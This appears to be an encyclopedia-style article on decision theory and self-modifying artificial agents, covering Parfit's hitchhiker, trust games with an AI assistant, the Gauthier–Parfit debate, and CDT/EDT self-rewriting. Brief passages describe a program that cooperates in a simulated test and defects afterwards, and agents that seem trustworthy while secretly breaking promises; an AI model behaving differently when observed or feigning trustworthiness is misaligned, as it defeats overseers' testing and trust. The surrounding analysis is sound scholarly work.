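# Self-modification by artificial agents to become more predictable

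## Why an agent might gain by being easy to predict

Many agreements require one side to act first and trust the other to do its part. A lender hands over money before being repaid, and an employer may train someone for months before seeing useful work. The side that goes first is a *predictor*, meaning any person, program or agent that acts on what it expects another agent to choose. If the predictor expects to lose out, it will turn down the deal, even if the deal would have left both sides better off.

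Economists and philosophers have long studied this problem in people, often as a question of *commitment*, which means taking a step now that fixes what an agent will do later or makes it harder to change. Artificial agents could also commit through *self-modification*, by changing their own code, weights, goals or decision procedure. People have only a weak version of this ability. An agent that can modify itself could in principle make itself keep its side of a bargain and let the other side check that it will. It is not obvious that it would do so, that the change would last after it thought further, or that it would be wise to make the change before understanding its situation.

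### Parfit's hitchhiker

The standard case comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A man's car breaks down at midnight in a desert, and only one other driver is near. He has nothing to give the stranger now, so he promises a large reward once they reach his home. The man is transparent, in that a blush or his tone of voice always gives away a lie. He is also what Parfit calls "never self-denying", meaning that he never does what he believes will be worse for himself. He knows that handing over the reward once he is home would be worse for him, so he cannot promise sincerely. The stranger sees this and drives away.

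Parfit argues that the man cannot save his life by simply deciding, in the desert, to keep his promise, because nobody can decide to do what he knows he will not do. To make that decision, the man would have to believe that he will sometimes act against his own interest. If he believes this only when it is true, he is not the never self-denying man of the story.

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) puts numbers on the case of an agent dying in a desert. A driver offers to take the agent to the city if it agrees to pay her $1,000 from a cash machine there. She cannot enforce payment, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. For the agent, dying is as bad as losing $1,000,000. The agent foresees that it will keep the money once it reaches the city, because it will already be safe. Its "yes" is therefore a lie, and 99 times in 100 the driver detects it and leaves the agent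 to die.

Once the agent reaches the cash machine, refusing to pay leaves it $1,000 better off. This causes a problem because the agent makes a new decision there, and the driver had to decide earlier whether to give it a ride, based on a prediction of what it would do.

The driver can be an ordinary person. As Yudkowsky observes in *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, she acts for understandable reasons, since she wants her fare. By contrast, an older puzzle, Newcomb's problem, involves a mysterious predictor that fills an opaque box with $1,000,000 only if it expects the agent to take that box alone and leave a second box holding $1,000. In a variant with transparent boxes, the agent sees the million before choosing. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that leaving the $1,000 in this variant is exactly equivalent to paying the driver.

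### The same problem as a trust game

Economists know this structure as a trust game. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, work through a version with an artificial agent in it. Alice has $100,000 in savings and can hire an AI assistant from a company, Bobble, to manage them. If the AI cooperates, it makes a profit of $50,000, which Alice and Bobble split. Bobble may instead have instructed the AI to fake a malfunction and siphon off the full $150,000. In thousands of dollars, with Alice's payoff first, the game is this:

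| | AI cooperates | AI defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If Alice trusts Bobble, Bobble gets 150 by defecting and 25 by cooperating. Alice can predict this, so she walks out and both get nothing, though each could have had 25. Alice is in the same position as the driver, with trusting corresponding to giving the ride and defecting to keeping the $1,000. But she risks losing 100, which is more than the driver loses in wasted petrol. If she can't tell whether Bobble will cooperate, she breaks even by trusting only when the chance of cooperation, *p*, satisfies 25*p* = 100(1 − *p*), which gives 80%.

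A hitchhiker who expected to need many more rides from drivers who talk to each other would have an ordinary selfish reason to pay. Parfit's case and Alice's both remove that reason because the game has only one round, so the agent's trustworthiness has to come from the agent itself or from some device it sets up beforehand.

### How good the driver has to be

Suppose the hitchhiker could turn itself into an agent that pays. Rescue is worth *V* to it and death is worth zero. The payment is *c*, and making the change reduces its payoff by *k*. The driver reads the agent's disposition correctly with probability *q*, whichever disposition it has.

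An agent that has become a payer gets the ride when the driver reads it correctly, and then pays. Its expected value is *q*(*V* − *c*) − *k*. An agent that remains a refuser gets the ride only when the driver misreads it, and then keeps the money, which is worth (1 − *q*)*V*. Becoming a payer is better when

*q*(*V* − *c*) − *k* > (1 − *q*)*V*,

which rearranges to

*q* > (*V* + *k*) / (2*V* − *c*).

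With *V* = $1,000,000, *c* = $1,000 and *k* = 0, the threshold is about 0.50025, so a driver barely better than a coin toss is enough. Yudkowsky argues informally that even a driver who is only fairly good at reading faces matters to anyone who values the shift in survival odds at more than $1,000. David Gauthier calls agents whom others can read imperfectly "translucent".

Larger costs raise the bar:

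| Payment *c* | Cost of the change *k* | Accuracy needed |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $0 | 50.03% |
| $1,000 | $100,000 | 55.0% |
| $1,000 | $500,000 | 75.0% |
| $100,000 | $0 | 52.6% |
| $500,000 | $0 | 66.7% |
| $500,000 | $400,000 | 93.3% |

At the values in the first row, adding a dollar to *k* moves the threshold about twice as far as adding a dollar to *c*. The agent pays *k* to change itself whether or not it gets the ride, but it pays the driver *c* only if it gets the ride, which happens about half the time near the threshold. Once *c* + *k* reaches *V*, the change is not worthwhile even if the driver reads the agent perfectly.

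At the 99% accuracy that Yudkowsky and Soares assume, a hitchhiker who will pay expects $989,010 and one who will refuse expects $10,000, so a refuser should be willing to spend any amount below $979,010 to become someone who pays. The transparent version of Newcomb's problem gives the same gap. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) calculate expected winnings of $990,010 for an agent bound to leave the $1,000 if it sees the million, and $11,000 for one that takes both boxes. Each figure is $1,000 higher than in the hitchhiker problem because the small box is available whatever the predictor did.

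The formula assumes that the driver is equally good at spotting payers and refusers. The agent has a reason to change only if the driver treats the two differently, so a driver who takes everyone or nobody gives it no such reason. The formula also covers only one ride. An agent that expects many such encounters can spread *k* over all of them, but it then also has to consider how its new disposition would fare in other kinds of encounters.

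Being easy to predict helps an agent only if the other side wants what it predicts the agent will do. The refuser's expected value, (1 − *q*)*V*, falls as the driver gets better at predicting what it will do. Parfit's stranded man was left behind because he was perfectly predictable, and he would have got home if he had been a better liar.

### What different agents do in the city

Whether an agent pays depends on how it weighs its options once it has arrived. Four ideas from decision theory recur in the literature.

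*Causal decision theory* (CDT) is the rule of choosing the act with the best expected causal effects. In the city, the only effect of paying that the agent cares about is losing $1,000, so a CDT agent refuses. Because it could foresee this refusal in the desert, it usually never reaches the city.

Under *evidential decision theory* (EDT), an agent chooses the act with the best expected outcome when the act itself is treated as evidence. In the original Newcomb's problem, an EDT agent leaves the $1,000 behind because doing so is evidence that the closed box contains the larger prize. In the city, paying would provide no such evidence because the agent can already see that it is safe, so it also refuses to pay.

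Yudkowsky and Soares proposed *functional decision theory* (FDT), under which an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure is run or predicted, including in the driver's forecast. An FDT agent reasons that if its procedure's output were "refuse", the driver would have left it in the desert, so it pays. MacDermott and his co-authors point out that an FDT agent needs to know what would follow if a procedure had a different output, and nobody can yet say how the agent would find that out, even in principle.

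A *policy* is a rule that fixes what an agent does in each situation it may meet. An *updateless* agent follows the policy that looked best from its prior beliefs, even after learning which situation it is in. Before anyone stopped, the best policy included "if I find myself in the city, pay", so the agent still pays after it arrives.

Updatelessness may explain FDT's answer. When MacDermott and colleagues wrote the theories out as formulas, an updateless version of CDT left the $1,000 in the transparent boxes, and a version of FDT that updates on what it sees took both boxes. But Yudkowsky holds that a "timeless" agent, an earlier design in the same family as FDT, would pay the driver even without being updateless. Nobody disputes that ordinary CDT and EDT agents refuse to pay, or that either would bind itself to pay if given the means while still in the desert.

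### Ways of becoming predictable

The economist Thomas Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) gives the classic account of why anyone would want to restrict their own choices. In its example, a buyer values a house at $20,000 but would like to pay $16,000. If he merely claims that $16,000 is his limit, the seller has no reason to believe him. So he makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him more than $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him, so the seller must accept $16,000 or lose the sale. Schelling shared the 2005 economics prize, and the Nobel Prize's *Press release* credited him with showing that a party can strengthen its position "by overtly worsening its own options".

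The buyer gains at the seller's expense, whereas the hitchhiker and the driver both benefit. An agent that can bind itself can use that ability both to make honest promises and to bargain hard.

*Self-binding* is a commitment that an agent imposes on itself. Schelling's bet does this with an outside device, so the agent keeps its old way of deciding but changes the payoffs it will face. A hitchhiker who had left $2,000 with a bank, and would lose it if he didn't pay the driver, could be as selfish as Parfit's man and still pay. But outside devices depend on other people. Schelling notes that the seller could look for the third party and offer them a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet.

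An agent can also stick to a policy of paying the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker without adding a penalty for breaking it or modifying itself. Agents that use functional decision theory (FDT) and updateless agents do this because their way of making decisions leads them to pay after the ride. This requires no setup, but the driver has to be able to recognise such an agent.

The agent can also rewrite itself. A CDT agent in the desert could replace the part of its code that will run at the cash machine. People do something like this slowly. Parfit mentions forming habits, changing one's work, reading certain books and having children as ways of altering one's own motives. A program might do it in a moment, but it could perhaps reverse the change just as quickly in the city. The change is therefore a commitment only if the new code will not or cannot undo it.

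Discussions of predictable agents often conflate three properties. An agent is *simple* if a short rule governs its conduct, *committed* if its later choice is settled or hard to change, and *legible* if others can read or infer its policy correctly with reasonable effort. A large, complicated program whose payment is held in escrow is committed but not simple. The man in Parfit's example was legible but not committed. A program that pays if a private coin lands heads is very simple, but nobody can predict from its code whether it will pay. A three-line program on a locked server is also simple, but it is illegible to everyone outside.

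The driver rewards commitment that she can see. Schelling likewise says that each of the bargaining devices he describes is a needless loss of flexibility unless the other side can see and understand it. Simplicity helps only so far as it makes a policy easier to understand or harder to abandon, so an agent that simplified itself for the sake of a bargain might give up abilities and gain nothing.

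### Why software may be different

A human driver has to judge a person by their face, but a predictor can in certain cases forecast an AI reliably by inspecting its source code and reasoning about it, or by running a copy in a simulated environment, according to *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024). MacDermott and his co-authors say the same of model weights, the learned numbers that determine how a neural network behaves, and expect AI systems to frequently face situations that are mostly thought experiments for people. In the trust game, when Bobble shares part of the code and Alice can pay $7,000 to test the AI in a sandbox before trusting it, Kovařík and colleagues find an equilibrium in which both do better than by walking away.

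For this to work, the code that the predictor reads must be the code that later runs. Having a neural network's weights doesn't mean understanding its policy, so inspection may fail where running a copy succeeds. But a program that could tell it was in a simulation might cooperate in the test and defect afterwards. Kovařík and his co-authors exclude this case by assuming that the AI either does not learn that it is in a simulation or cannot react to the fact. Private randomness, such as the coin above, also limits what any simulation can reveal.

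So software makes high values of *q* plausible and may make *k* small, and the formula favors becoming a payer most when both are true. The evidence on whether real agents would become payers is uneven. Philosophers disagree about whether an agent that had good reason to become a payer also has good reason to pay. Formal analysis can show which agents would rewrite themselves and into what, even in harder cases such as counterfactual mugging, where the agent must pay after losing a coin toss, but the results hold only for agents that fit the model. Theorems in program equilibrium, the study of programs that read each other's code, establish exactly what such programs can achieve, but not whether anyone will build them. Experiments with learning agents and language models show what existing systems do in settings the experimenters chose. For more capable agents, there are only arguments that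 no one can yet test, and the worry about committing too early rests largely on these.

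## Arguments from philosophy: adopting a disposition and acting on it

Nobody in this debate denies that a hitchhiker who can turn himself into someone who pays should do so while he is still in the desert. The dispute is about whether the rationality of acquiring that disposition also makes it rational to hand over the money when he reaches the cash machine. Parfit thought it did not. The philosopher David Gauthier thought it did, and the two argued about it for years.

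Their disagreement is relevant to whether a commitment would last. An agent that thinks paying is a mistake, even if the disposition to pay is useful, has a reason to look for a way out, unlike an agent that thinks paying is the right choice.

### Parfit's rational irrationality

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit discusses the Self-interest Theory (S), according to which each person should do whatever will be best for himself. Many people would be worse off if they were never self-denying, so under S, they should acquire some other disposition if they can. They will then sometimes act in ways that are irrational under S. Parfit denies that this counts against S. If a doctor tells a patient to move to a healthier climate, and the patient refuses and dies, the doctor's advice was still good.

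His main example is an armed robbery. A man breaks into a house and threatens to shoot the owner's children, one by one, unless the owner opens the safe where he keeps his gold within five minutes. The police need at least fifteen minutes to arrive. Refusing is dangerous, but so is handing over the gold, because the family could report the robber's car, which gives him a reason to kill them all. But the owner has read Schelling, and he has a drug at hand that causes brief insanity. He drinks it and soon tells the robber that he loves his children, so please kill them. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber can only flee.

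Parfit holds that taking the drug is rational on any plausible theory, but that the owner acts irrationally under its influence. He calls this "rational irrationality". The case counts against the principle that if it is rational to acquire a motive and irrational to lose it, then acting on the motive cannot be irrational. While the robber is in the house, it would be irrational for the owner to sober up, but his behavior is still irrational.

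A drugged man hardly chooses what he does, so Parfit adds a case without a drug. Kate is a writer who believes that how well her life goes depends only on the quality of her experience. Her desire to write good books is so strong that she often works herself into exhaustion and depression. She could stop only by caring less about the books, but then her work would bore her and she would be worse off overall. So she keeps the desire and accepts that some of what it leads her to do is irrational. A hitchhiker who pays the $1,000 could likewise keep his disposition to pay and accept that paying is irrational.

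Parfit argues that the self-interest theory (S) could not show that keeping a costly promise is rational by recommending that people believe it is. If S is true, the belief is false, because S implies that keeping such a promise is irrational. If S is false, its recommendations are not evidence for anything. At most, in a world where nobody could lie, it might be rational to deceive ourselves about rationality.

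### Gauthier's constrained maximizers

Gauthier gave the opposite answer in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He held that an act is rational if it comes from a disposition that is best for the agent to have. He compared two dispositions. A *straightforward maximizer* always does what is best for itself given what others do. A *constrained maximizer* cooperates with partners it expects to cooperate, provided the joint result is reasonably fair and leaves it better off than if no one cooperated. With anyone else, it behaves like a straightforward maximizer.

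Gauthier used the prisoner's dilemma to argue that constraint is the better disposition. In this game, each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to none. An agent gets 1 if it exploits a cooperator and 0 if its partner exploits it. Each gets *u′* if neither cooperates and *u″* if both do, with 0 < *u′* < *u″* < 1.

A share *r* of the population consists of constrained maximizers. When two of them meet, they recognise each other and cooperate with probability *p*. When one meets a straightforward maximizer, it misjudges its partner and suffers exploitation with probability *q*. Otherwise nobody cooperates. *Prisoner Dilemma in maximization constrained* (2021) gives Gauthier's expected payoffs for the two dispositions. A straightforward maximizer starts from *u′* and gains 1 − *u′* each time it exploits someone:

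*u′* + *rq*(1 − *u′*).

A constrained maximizer gains *u″* − *u′* each time it cooperates with its own kind, and loses *u′* each time it meets an exploiter and misjudges it:

*u′* + *rp*(*u″* − *u′*) − (1 − *r*)*qu′*.

Constraint pays better when *rp*(*u″* − *u′*) is greater than *rq*(1 − *u′*) + (1 − *r*)*qu′*. Dividing both sides by *rq*(*u″* − *u′*) gives Gauthier's condition:

*p*/*q* > (1 − *u′*)/(*u″* − *u′*) + (1 − *r*)*u′* / (*r*(*u″* − *u′*)).

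The term (1 − *u′*)/(*u″* − *u′*) is the ratio of the gain from exploiting a cooperator to the gain from cooperating. The rest represents the loss from meeting exploiters, which grows as constrained maximizers become rarer.

If *u′* = 1/3, *u″* = 2/3 and *r* = 1/2, the right-hand side is 2 + 1 = 3. For constraint to be the better disposition, constrained maximizers must then succeed with each other more than three times as often as they fall victim to exploiters. If *p* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.2, a constrained maximizer has an expected utility of 0.433 and a straightforward one 0.400. If *q* rises to 0.4, the constrained maximizer's expected utility falls to 0.400 and the straightforward one's rises to 0.467, so straightforward maximization is better.

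At these payoffs the condition simplifies to *p*/*q* > 1 + 1/*r*, which makes the effect of the population easy to see:

| Share of constrained maximizers | *p*/*q* must exceed | *q* must stay below, even if *p* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.1 | 47% |
| 50% | 3 | 33% |
| 25% | 5 | 20% |
| 10% | 11 | 9% |
| 1% | 101 | 1% |

This requirement is much stricter than in the hitchhiker case, where the driver only had to predict slightly better than a coin toss. Part of the difference comes from the stakes. If *u′* is 0.1 and *u″* is 0.9, with half the population constrained, the required ratio falls to 1.25. But Gauthier's agents also have to judge their partners, not just be judged by them, and they lose when they judge badly.

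The table also shows that constraint is hard to establish. If *p*/*q* is 4, constraint is advantageous only if more than a third of the population already practises it. If agents copy whichever disposition is doing better, constraint spreads to the whole population if it starts above that share and disappears if it starts below it. The first few agents to constrain themselves would lose by doing so unless they could seek each other out.

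Franssen (1994) raises a related objection in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*. He refines the model to allow for accidental exploitation, but still denies that it shows constraint to be a rational strategic choice. In his view, the argument suits a single actor entering a population of simple rule-followers, but would need very demanding assumptions to apply to two rational actors who each choose a disposition based on what the other might choose.

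A defender of Gauthier can reply that someone designing a program to release among existing programs is in roughly the position Franssen describes. The philosopher Peter Danielson took this designer's view, and Steven Kuhn, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, finds it more convincing than treating a visible intention as a move in the game. If a player would benefit from ignoring an intention, the other player has little reason to expect them to carry it out. A program's rule differs from such an intention because it defines what sort of player the program is.

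The rule is hard to write down, though. "Cooperate if the other would cooperate if I did" gives no clear instruction to two copies of the same program, because each one's move depends on the other's. Danielson built an approximation that does cooperate with copies of itself. He also built the reciprocal cooperator, which cooperates only with partners whose cooperation depends on its own. It does as well as the constrained maximizer against copies of itself and against constant defectors, and better against unconditional cooperators, because it exploits them. So constraint may not be the best disposition even among programs that can read each other. But the reciprocal cooperator's advantage depends on there being unconditional cooperators to exploit, and agents who cooperate with everyone are unlikely to prosper for long.

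### Appearing constrained without being so

Parfit's simpler objection was that the most profitable disposition may be to seem trustworthy while remaining a straightforward maximizer. Such an agent gets into the same agreements as everyone else. It often keeps its word to protect its reputation, but it breaks its promises whenever it can do so secretly and profit.

Gauthier's formula shows roughly how convincing the mimic would have to be. In a population of only constrained maximizers, with *u′* = 1/3 and *u″* = 2/3 again, the threshold is 2. A mimic therefore does better than a genuine cooperator if others mistake it for a cooperator more than half as often as they recognize a genuine one.

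Gauthier replied in *Morals by Agreement* that people are too translucent to keep this up, because their real intentions would sometimes show during negotiations. He also expected constrained maximizers to be good at spotting insincerity, since their disposition would otherwise do them little good. He later gave up the claim that people could not deceive each other, and suggested instead that the benefits of being able to promise sincerely would outweigh the losses from keeping promises one could have broken undetected. In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit (2001) asks what those benefits could be if insincerity works just as well. Peace of mind might be one, but he thinks it is too small a benefit to support the argument, and that Gauthier needed his original premise.

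Parfit seems right about this. The formula survives the objection but applies only to agents whose *p*/*q* is high enough, and whether it is high enough is an empirical question for each kind of agent. A program has very little opportunity for mimicry if its partners can read and understand the code it is running, but a program whose code is hidden or opaque may have more opportunity than any human being.

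### When a useful disposition turns harmful

Transparency also rewards dispositions less attractive than honesty. Parfit defines a threat as a declaration that you will do something bad for both sides unless the other side complies. Among transparent, self-interested people, someone who always carried out his threats could demand the largest share of every joint project, or even make slaves of the others. The others can defend themselves by becoming threat-ignorers, because nobody has a reason to make a threat he can see will fail. Parfit concludes that if everyone were transparent, each person would probably do best as a trustworthy threat-ignorer.

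He then tests Gauthier's view with a case set on a desert island. One man keeps another as his slave by threatening to blow up the island. The slave frees himself by becoming a threat-ignorer in a way the first man can see. The first man then forgets this and threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. The threat-ignorer refuses, knowing what will follow, and both men die. Becoming a threat-ignorer was rational, and the question is whether refusing the coconut was rational too.

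In 1986 Gauthier argued that if it is rational to adopt a disposition, it is rational to act on it. He later allowed an agent to abandon a disposition once it is clear that acquiring it made his life go worse. Against this, Parfit changes his story of a man disposed to ignore threats. Suppose the disposition had already saved the man's life once, and a rescue party has now landed on the beach. The disposition has still been good for him on balance, so on Gauthier's revised view he should refuse to hand over the coconut, even though he will die.

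The obvious repair is to count only dispositions that are worth having at the time of the act. Applying each version of the view to the hitchhiker as well shows what that repair costs:

| Acting on a disposition is rational if... | Refusing the coconut | Refusing it when the disposition once saved one's life | Paying the driver in the city |
|---|---|---|---|
| acquiring it looked best at the time | Rational | Rational | Rational |
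| acquiring it still seems to have been good for one's life | Irrational | Rational | Rational |
| having it is good for one now | Irrational | Irrational | Irrational |

Only the version in the last row gives a sensible answer about coconuts in both cases, and it implies that the hitchhiker should keep his money. Parfit argues that Gauthier shows, at most, that being trustworthy benefits people while they are negotiating. The argument still works if one promise falls due while its maker is negotiating the next, as sometimes happens, but a single ride involves no such overlap.

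Gauthier also replied that a truly trustworthy person cannot break a promise, so it makes no sense to say that he ought to. Parfit answers that a man who cannot bring himself to hand over the coconut may escape some kinds of criticism, but his inability doesn't make his refusal rational. Gauthier also argued, using the example of nuclear deterrence, that if it is rational to adopt a policy of retaliating, the acts that the policy requires cannot be irrational. The philosopher David Lewis rejected this inference because, as Parfit explains, the country's disposition to retaliate protects it, while the retaliation itself adds no protection and would be an unwelcome side effect of a policy that was worth having.

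Gauthier had the most trouble with the robbery case. He claimed that the owner's crazy acts are rational because they convince the robber that threats are useless. Parfit then supposed that the robber had watched the owner take the drug and knew what it did. If the owner burns his own manuscripts because he wants to preserve them, the act now achieves nothing, but it comes from an advantageous disposition, so on Gauthier's view it is still rational. Gauthier answered that "rationality" was a technical term in their discussion. Parfit replied that he had been asking about rationality in the ordinary sense, and that Gauthier's view would be trivial if it merely stipulated what the word meant.

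### The toxin puzzle

Parfit's agents use drugs and hypnotists to change themselves. Gauthier's argument requires agents who can change themselves just by deciding to, and he claimed that a leader who thought retaliation irrational could not intend to retaliate. In 1983 the philosopher Gregory Kavka, who also worked on deterrence, devised a puzzle that isolates the question of whether an agent can intend to do something it thinks irrational.

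A billionaire offers a man a vial of toxin that would make him painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. The man will receive a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, he intends to drink the toxin tomorrow afternoon. The money will be in his account before he is due to drink, and he is free to change his mind and keep it. Kavka ruled out tricks such as hypnosis or a side bet that would punish the man for not drinking.

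If the money is worth 100 and the illness costs 10, the payoffs are these:

| | Intends at midnight | Does not intend |
|---|---|---|
| Drinks | 90 | −10 |
| Does not drink | 100 | 0 |

In the afternoon, not drinking is worth 10 more than drinking, whatever happened at midnight. Kavka argued that a rational person can see this in advance. He knows that he will not drink, so he cannot intend to, and he gets nothing. Gauthier argued that someone who sincerely intends to drink cannot get the payoff of 100, because he cannot also plan to change his mind. On his view, the rational act in the afternoon is the best one compatible with that intention, so the person drinks and gets 90.

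An agent that can rewrite itself could install code that makes it drink the toxin, an option that Kavka excluded. If the change has some cost *k*, the agent can expect 90 − *k*. It would not need to believe that drinking is rational, just as the owner of the safe did not believe that his ravings were. As in the hitchhiker's case, this works only if the agent will not undo the change once it has what it wanted.

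### Sophisticated and resolute choice

The philosopher Edward McClennen described two ways of handling plans that an agent will later be tempted to drop. A *sophisticated* chooser predicts what it will choose at each later point and picks the best of the plans it would carry out. A *resolute* chooser picks the plan with the best overall outcome and follows it, even at points where it would have chosen differently if it had started there.

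Suppose the hitchhiker's driver never makes a mistake, rescue is worth $1,000,000 and the fare is $1,000. A sophisticated chooser that cannot bind itself stays in the desert. If it can buy a binding device for $100,000, it does and ends up with $899,000. A resolute chooser ends up with $999,000 because it needs no device. An updateless agent is resolute in this sense.

The practical case for resolute choice is that the resolute agent does better by the standard both agents accept. In *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*, McClennen connected resolute choice to Gauthier's idea of constrained maximization. A constrained maximizer can keep its agreements because it is following a plan, and it needs no mechanism to force it.

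Defenders of sophisticated choice ask what reason the plan provides once it has served its purpose. Parfit asks this about a leader who carries out a threat of retaliation after deterrence has failed. Her prospects once depended on her willingness to retaliate, he says, but "why should she remain faithful now?" A resolute chooser can answer that agents who would ask this question in the city never get there. Parfit could accept this as an excellent reason to become an agent that doesn't ask, which S already recommends.

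Resolute choosers also have to decide how firmly to stick to a plan when something unexpected happens, such as a rescue party appearing on the beach. They could write exceptions into the plan, but Gauthier points out that a disposition to ignore threats may lose some of its value if it has exceptions, presumably because others can exploit them. Parfit adds that if a disposition to ignore threats can have an exception for disasters, trustworthiness can have exceptions too, and these would undermine Gauthier's argument for keeping disadvantageous promises.

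### What thought experiments can settle

These cases show that if an act is rational only when it is the best option from that point on, a rational agent will sometimes do better by making itself act irrationally. Anyone who finds this unacceptable and ties the rationality of acts to dispositions instead has to explain why it is rational to pay the driver but irrational to refuse the coconut. None of Gauthier's revisions explained this, and in 2013 he stopped describing rational cooperators as constrained maximizers. Parfit has the better argument about what to call rational, but both men give the hitchhiker in the desert the same advice, which is to become someone who pays.

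Thought experiments cannot show whether a built agent would pay at the cash machine, because that depends on how the agent works, not on which philosopher was right. An agent that shares Parfit's view and has locked its code will pay but regard the payment as irrational, so it has a reason to look for flaws in the lock. An agent that pays because it accepts Gauthier's view needs no lock, but it may stop paying if someone tells it about Parfit's coconut example.

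## Formal analysis: which agents would rewrite themselves, and into what

A decision theory written as a formula determines whether an agent that follows it would replace its own way of deciding, if it could, and what it would choose instead. The answer does not depend on what philosophers conclude about paying the driver. Agents that use causal decision theory (CDT) or evidential decision theory (EDT) would both change, but neither would become an agent that pays every driver.

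### A rewrite before the driver arrives

Suppose a CDT agent in the desert can change the code it will run at the cash machine before a driver arrives and reads that code. She predicts correctly 99% of the time whether the agent will pay her. Because the rewrite causally affects her prediction, the agent considers that effect when deciding whether to rewrite itself. The fare is $1,000 and rescue is worth $1,000,000, so the agent changes its code to make itself pay.

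Now suppose a different driver forecasts what the agent will do in the city, including any changes it will make to itself first, using a copy of its code that she got from the manufacturer a week ago. She never looks at the agent itself, and nothing it does in the desert can alter the copy. If *r* is the chance that she will stop, a rule of paying her is worth *r* × $999,000 and a rule of refusing is worth *r* × $1,000,000. Refusing looks better whatever *r* is, so the agent has no causal reason to modify itself to pay her. She can work this out from the copy, so she usually drives past.

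Two rounds of Newcomb's problem illustrate the difference in dollars. One predictor scans the agent's code at noon, the agent can rewrite itself at one o'clock, and another predictor scans the code at two. The agent plays both rounds in the evening. Each predictor is right 99% of the time and puts $1,000,000 in a closed box only if it predicts that the agent will take that box and leave the $1,000 beside it. The noon predictor takes the possible rewrite into account. Let *p* be the probability that the noon predictor's box is full.

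| Rule installed at one o'clock | CDT agent's estimate, noon predictor | CDT agent's estimate, two o'clock predictor | Average winnings of agents with this rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the $1,000 in both rounds | $1,000,000*p* | $990,000 | $1,980,000 |
| Leave it only for the two o'clock predictor | $1,000,000*p* + $1,000 | $990,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Take it in both rounds | $1,000,000*p* + $1,000 | $11,000 | $22,000 |

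The CDT agent treats *p* as the same in every row, so it installs the middle rule. It calculates that this gains it $1,000, but agents with the middle rule win $979,000 less on average than agents with the first rule.

A causal decision theorist can reject the last column, because the noon predictor has already made its forecast by one o'clock, and the middle rule then pays $1,000 more than the first whatever the forecast was. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that authors often claim one theory outperforms another without defining good performance. He proposes judging a theory by how a population would fare if everyone in it were made to follow the theory. The last column uses a similar measure, which suits a designer choosing what to build. It is less persuasive to an agent that already exists and knows someone has scanned it.

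### The son of CDT

Decision theorists call the agent with the middle rule "son of CDT". Arbital's *Son of CDT*, an entry in an online encyclopedia, explains that this successor acts as if it controls whatever is both logically correlated with its actions and causally downstream of its creation. Because the cutoff depends on causal order rather than clock time, the successor still won't cooperate with a predictor that uses the noon scan to make its forecast next year. Any further agents the successor builds keep the same cutoff.

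*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) shows how the line arises, using an agent that will play the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. The agent can rewrite itself once before it is copied and once afterwards.

Before it is copied, a CDT agent rewrites itself to cooperate, because the copy will inherit the change and each will get 2 instead of 1. If it doesn't make the change then, neither copy will make it later, because each treats the other's choice as independent of its own and so expects to gain by defecting. The agent's goals are the same before and after the copying, but afterward it no longer believes that its choice affects its opponent's.

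Soares and Fallenstein conclude that at any given moment a CDT agent would commit itself to judging its later choices by their causal effects as seen from that moment. The commitment protects the agent in Newcomb-like problems that start later, but anyone with a copy of its code from before the commitment can still put it in one that has already started.

They illustrate the danger with a blackmailer. A researcher has the original code of an AI that trades shares, and a virus that, once released, will cost each of them $150 million unless the AI pays the researcher $100 million. The researcher will release the virus only if the AI seems sure to pay. In the meantime, the AI has a chance to patch itself so that it will never pay. If the AI were the kind of program that would do this, the researcher could tell from the original code and would give up.

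A CDT agent refuses the patch. It reasons that the patch cannot change a forecast based on the old code, so if the virus is coming anyway, the patch would only raise its loss from $100 million to $150 million. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that such an agent might even pay $49 million to avoid the patch. Acting earlier wouldn't help, because the original code predates any decision the agent could make. Developers usually keep old versions of their software, so this weakness could matter in practice.

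How a CDT agent rewrites itself also depends on whom it expects to meet. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a predictor that rewards agents for always choosing the alphabetically first option. A CDT agent that expected to meet this predictor often enough would rewrite itself to choose that way. Yudkowsky and Soares call a problem unfair if it rewards an agent for how it decides, rather than for what it does or what others predict it will do. Parfit's driver is fair because she cares only about being paid. A driver who gave rides only to agents with short programs would be unfair, and would give agents a reason to simplify themselves that had nothing to do with paying.

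### EDT before and after the rescue

Whether an EDT agent rewrites itself depends on what it already knows. In the desert, becoming a payer is strong evidence that it will get a ride, so it rewrites itself, as the CDT agent does. It would also do so for the driver with the week-old copy, because making itself a payer is evidence that the driver, running through the same code, foresaw the change and will stop.

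If someone offers the agent the rewrite after it reaches the city, it declines because it already knows that the driver stopped.

| When the agent can rewrite itself | CDT agent | EDT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Before the driver makes her forecast | Becomes a payer | Becomes a payer |
| After her forecast, before the agent learns the result | Declines | Becomes a payer |
| After the rescue | Declines | Declines |

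The EDT agent's answer in the middle row depends on its having limited knowledge of its own behavior. Soares and Fallenstein point out that an agent that is certain what it will do can't calculate the consequences of doing something else, because it would be conditioning on an event with probability zero. And if the agent has already worked out from its own code what the driver's copy will do, its decision gives it no further evidence about the driver.

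An EDT agent can also protect itself by avoiding information. Yudkowsky and Soares note that it would pay for a blindfold in the version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. If it can't see whether the large box is full, leaving the $1,000 is still evidence that the box is full, so it leaves the money. If the predictor expects this and fills the box as in the original problem, the blindfold is worth $979,000.

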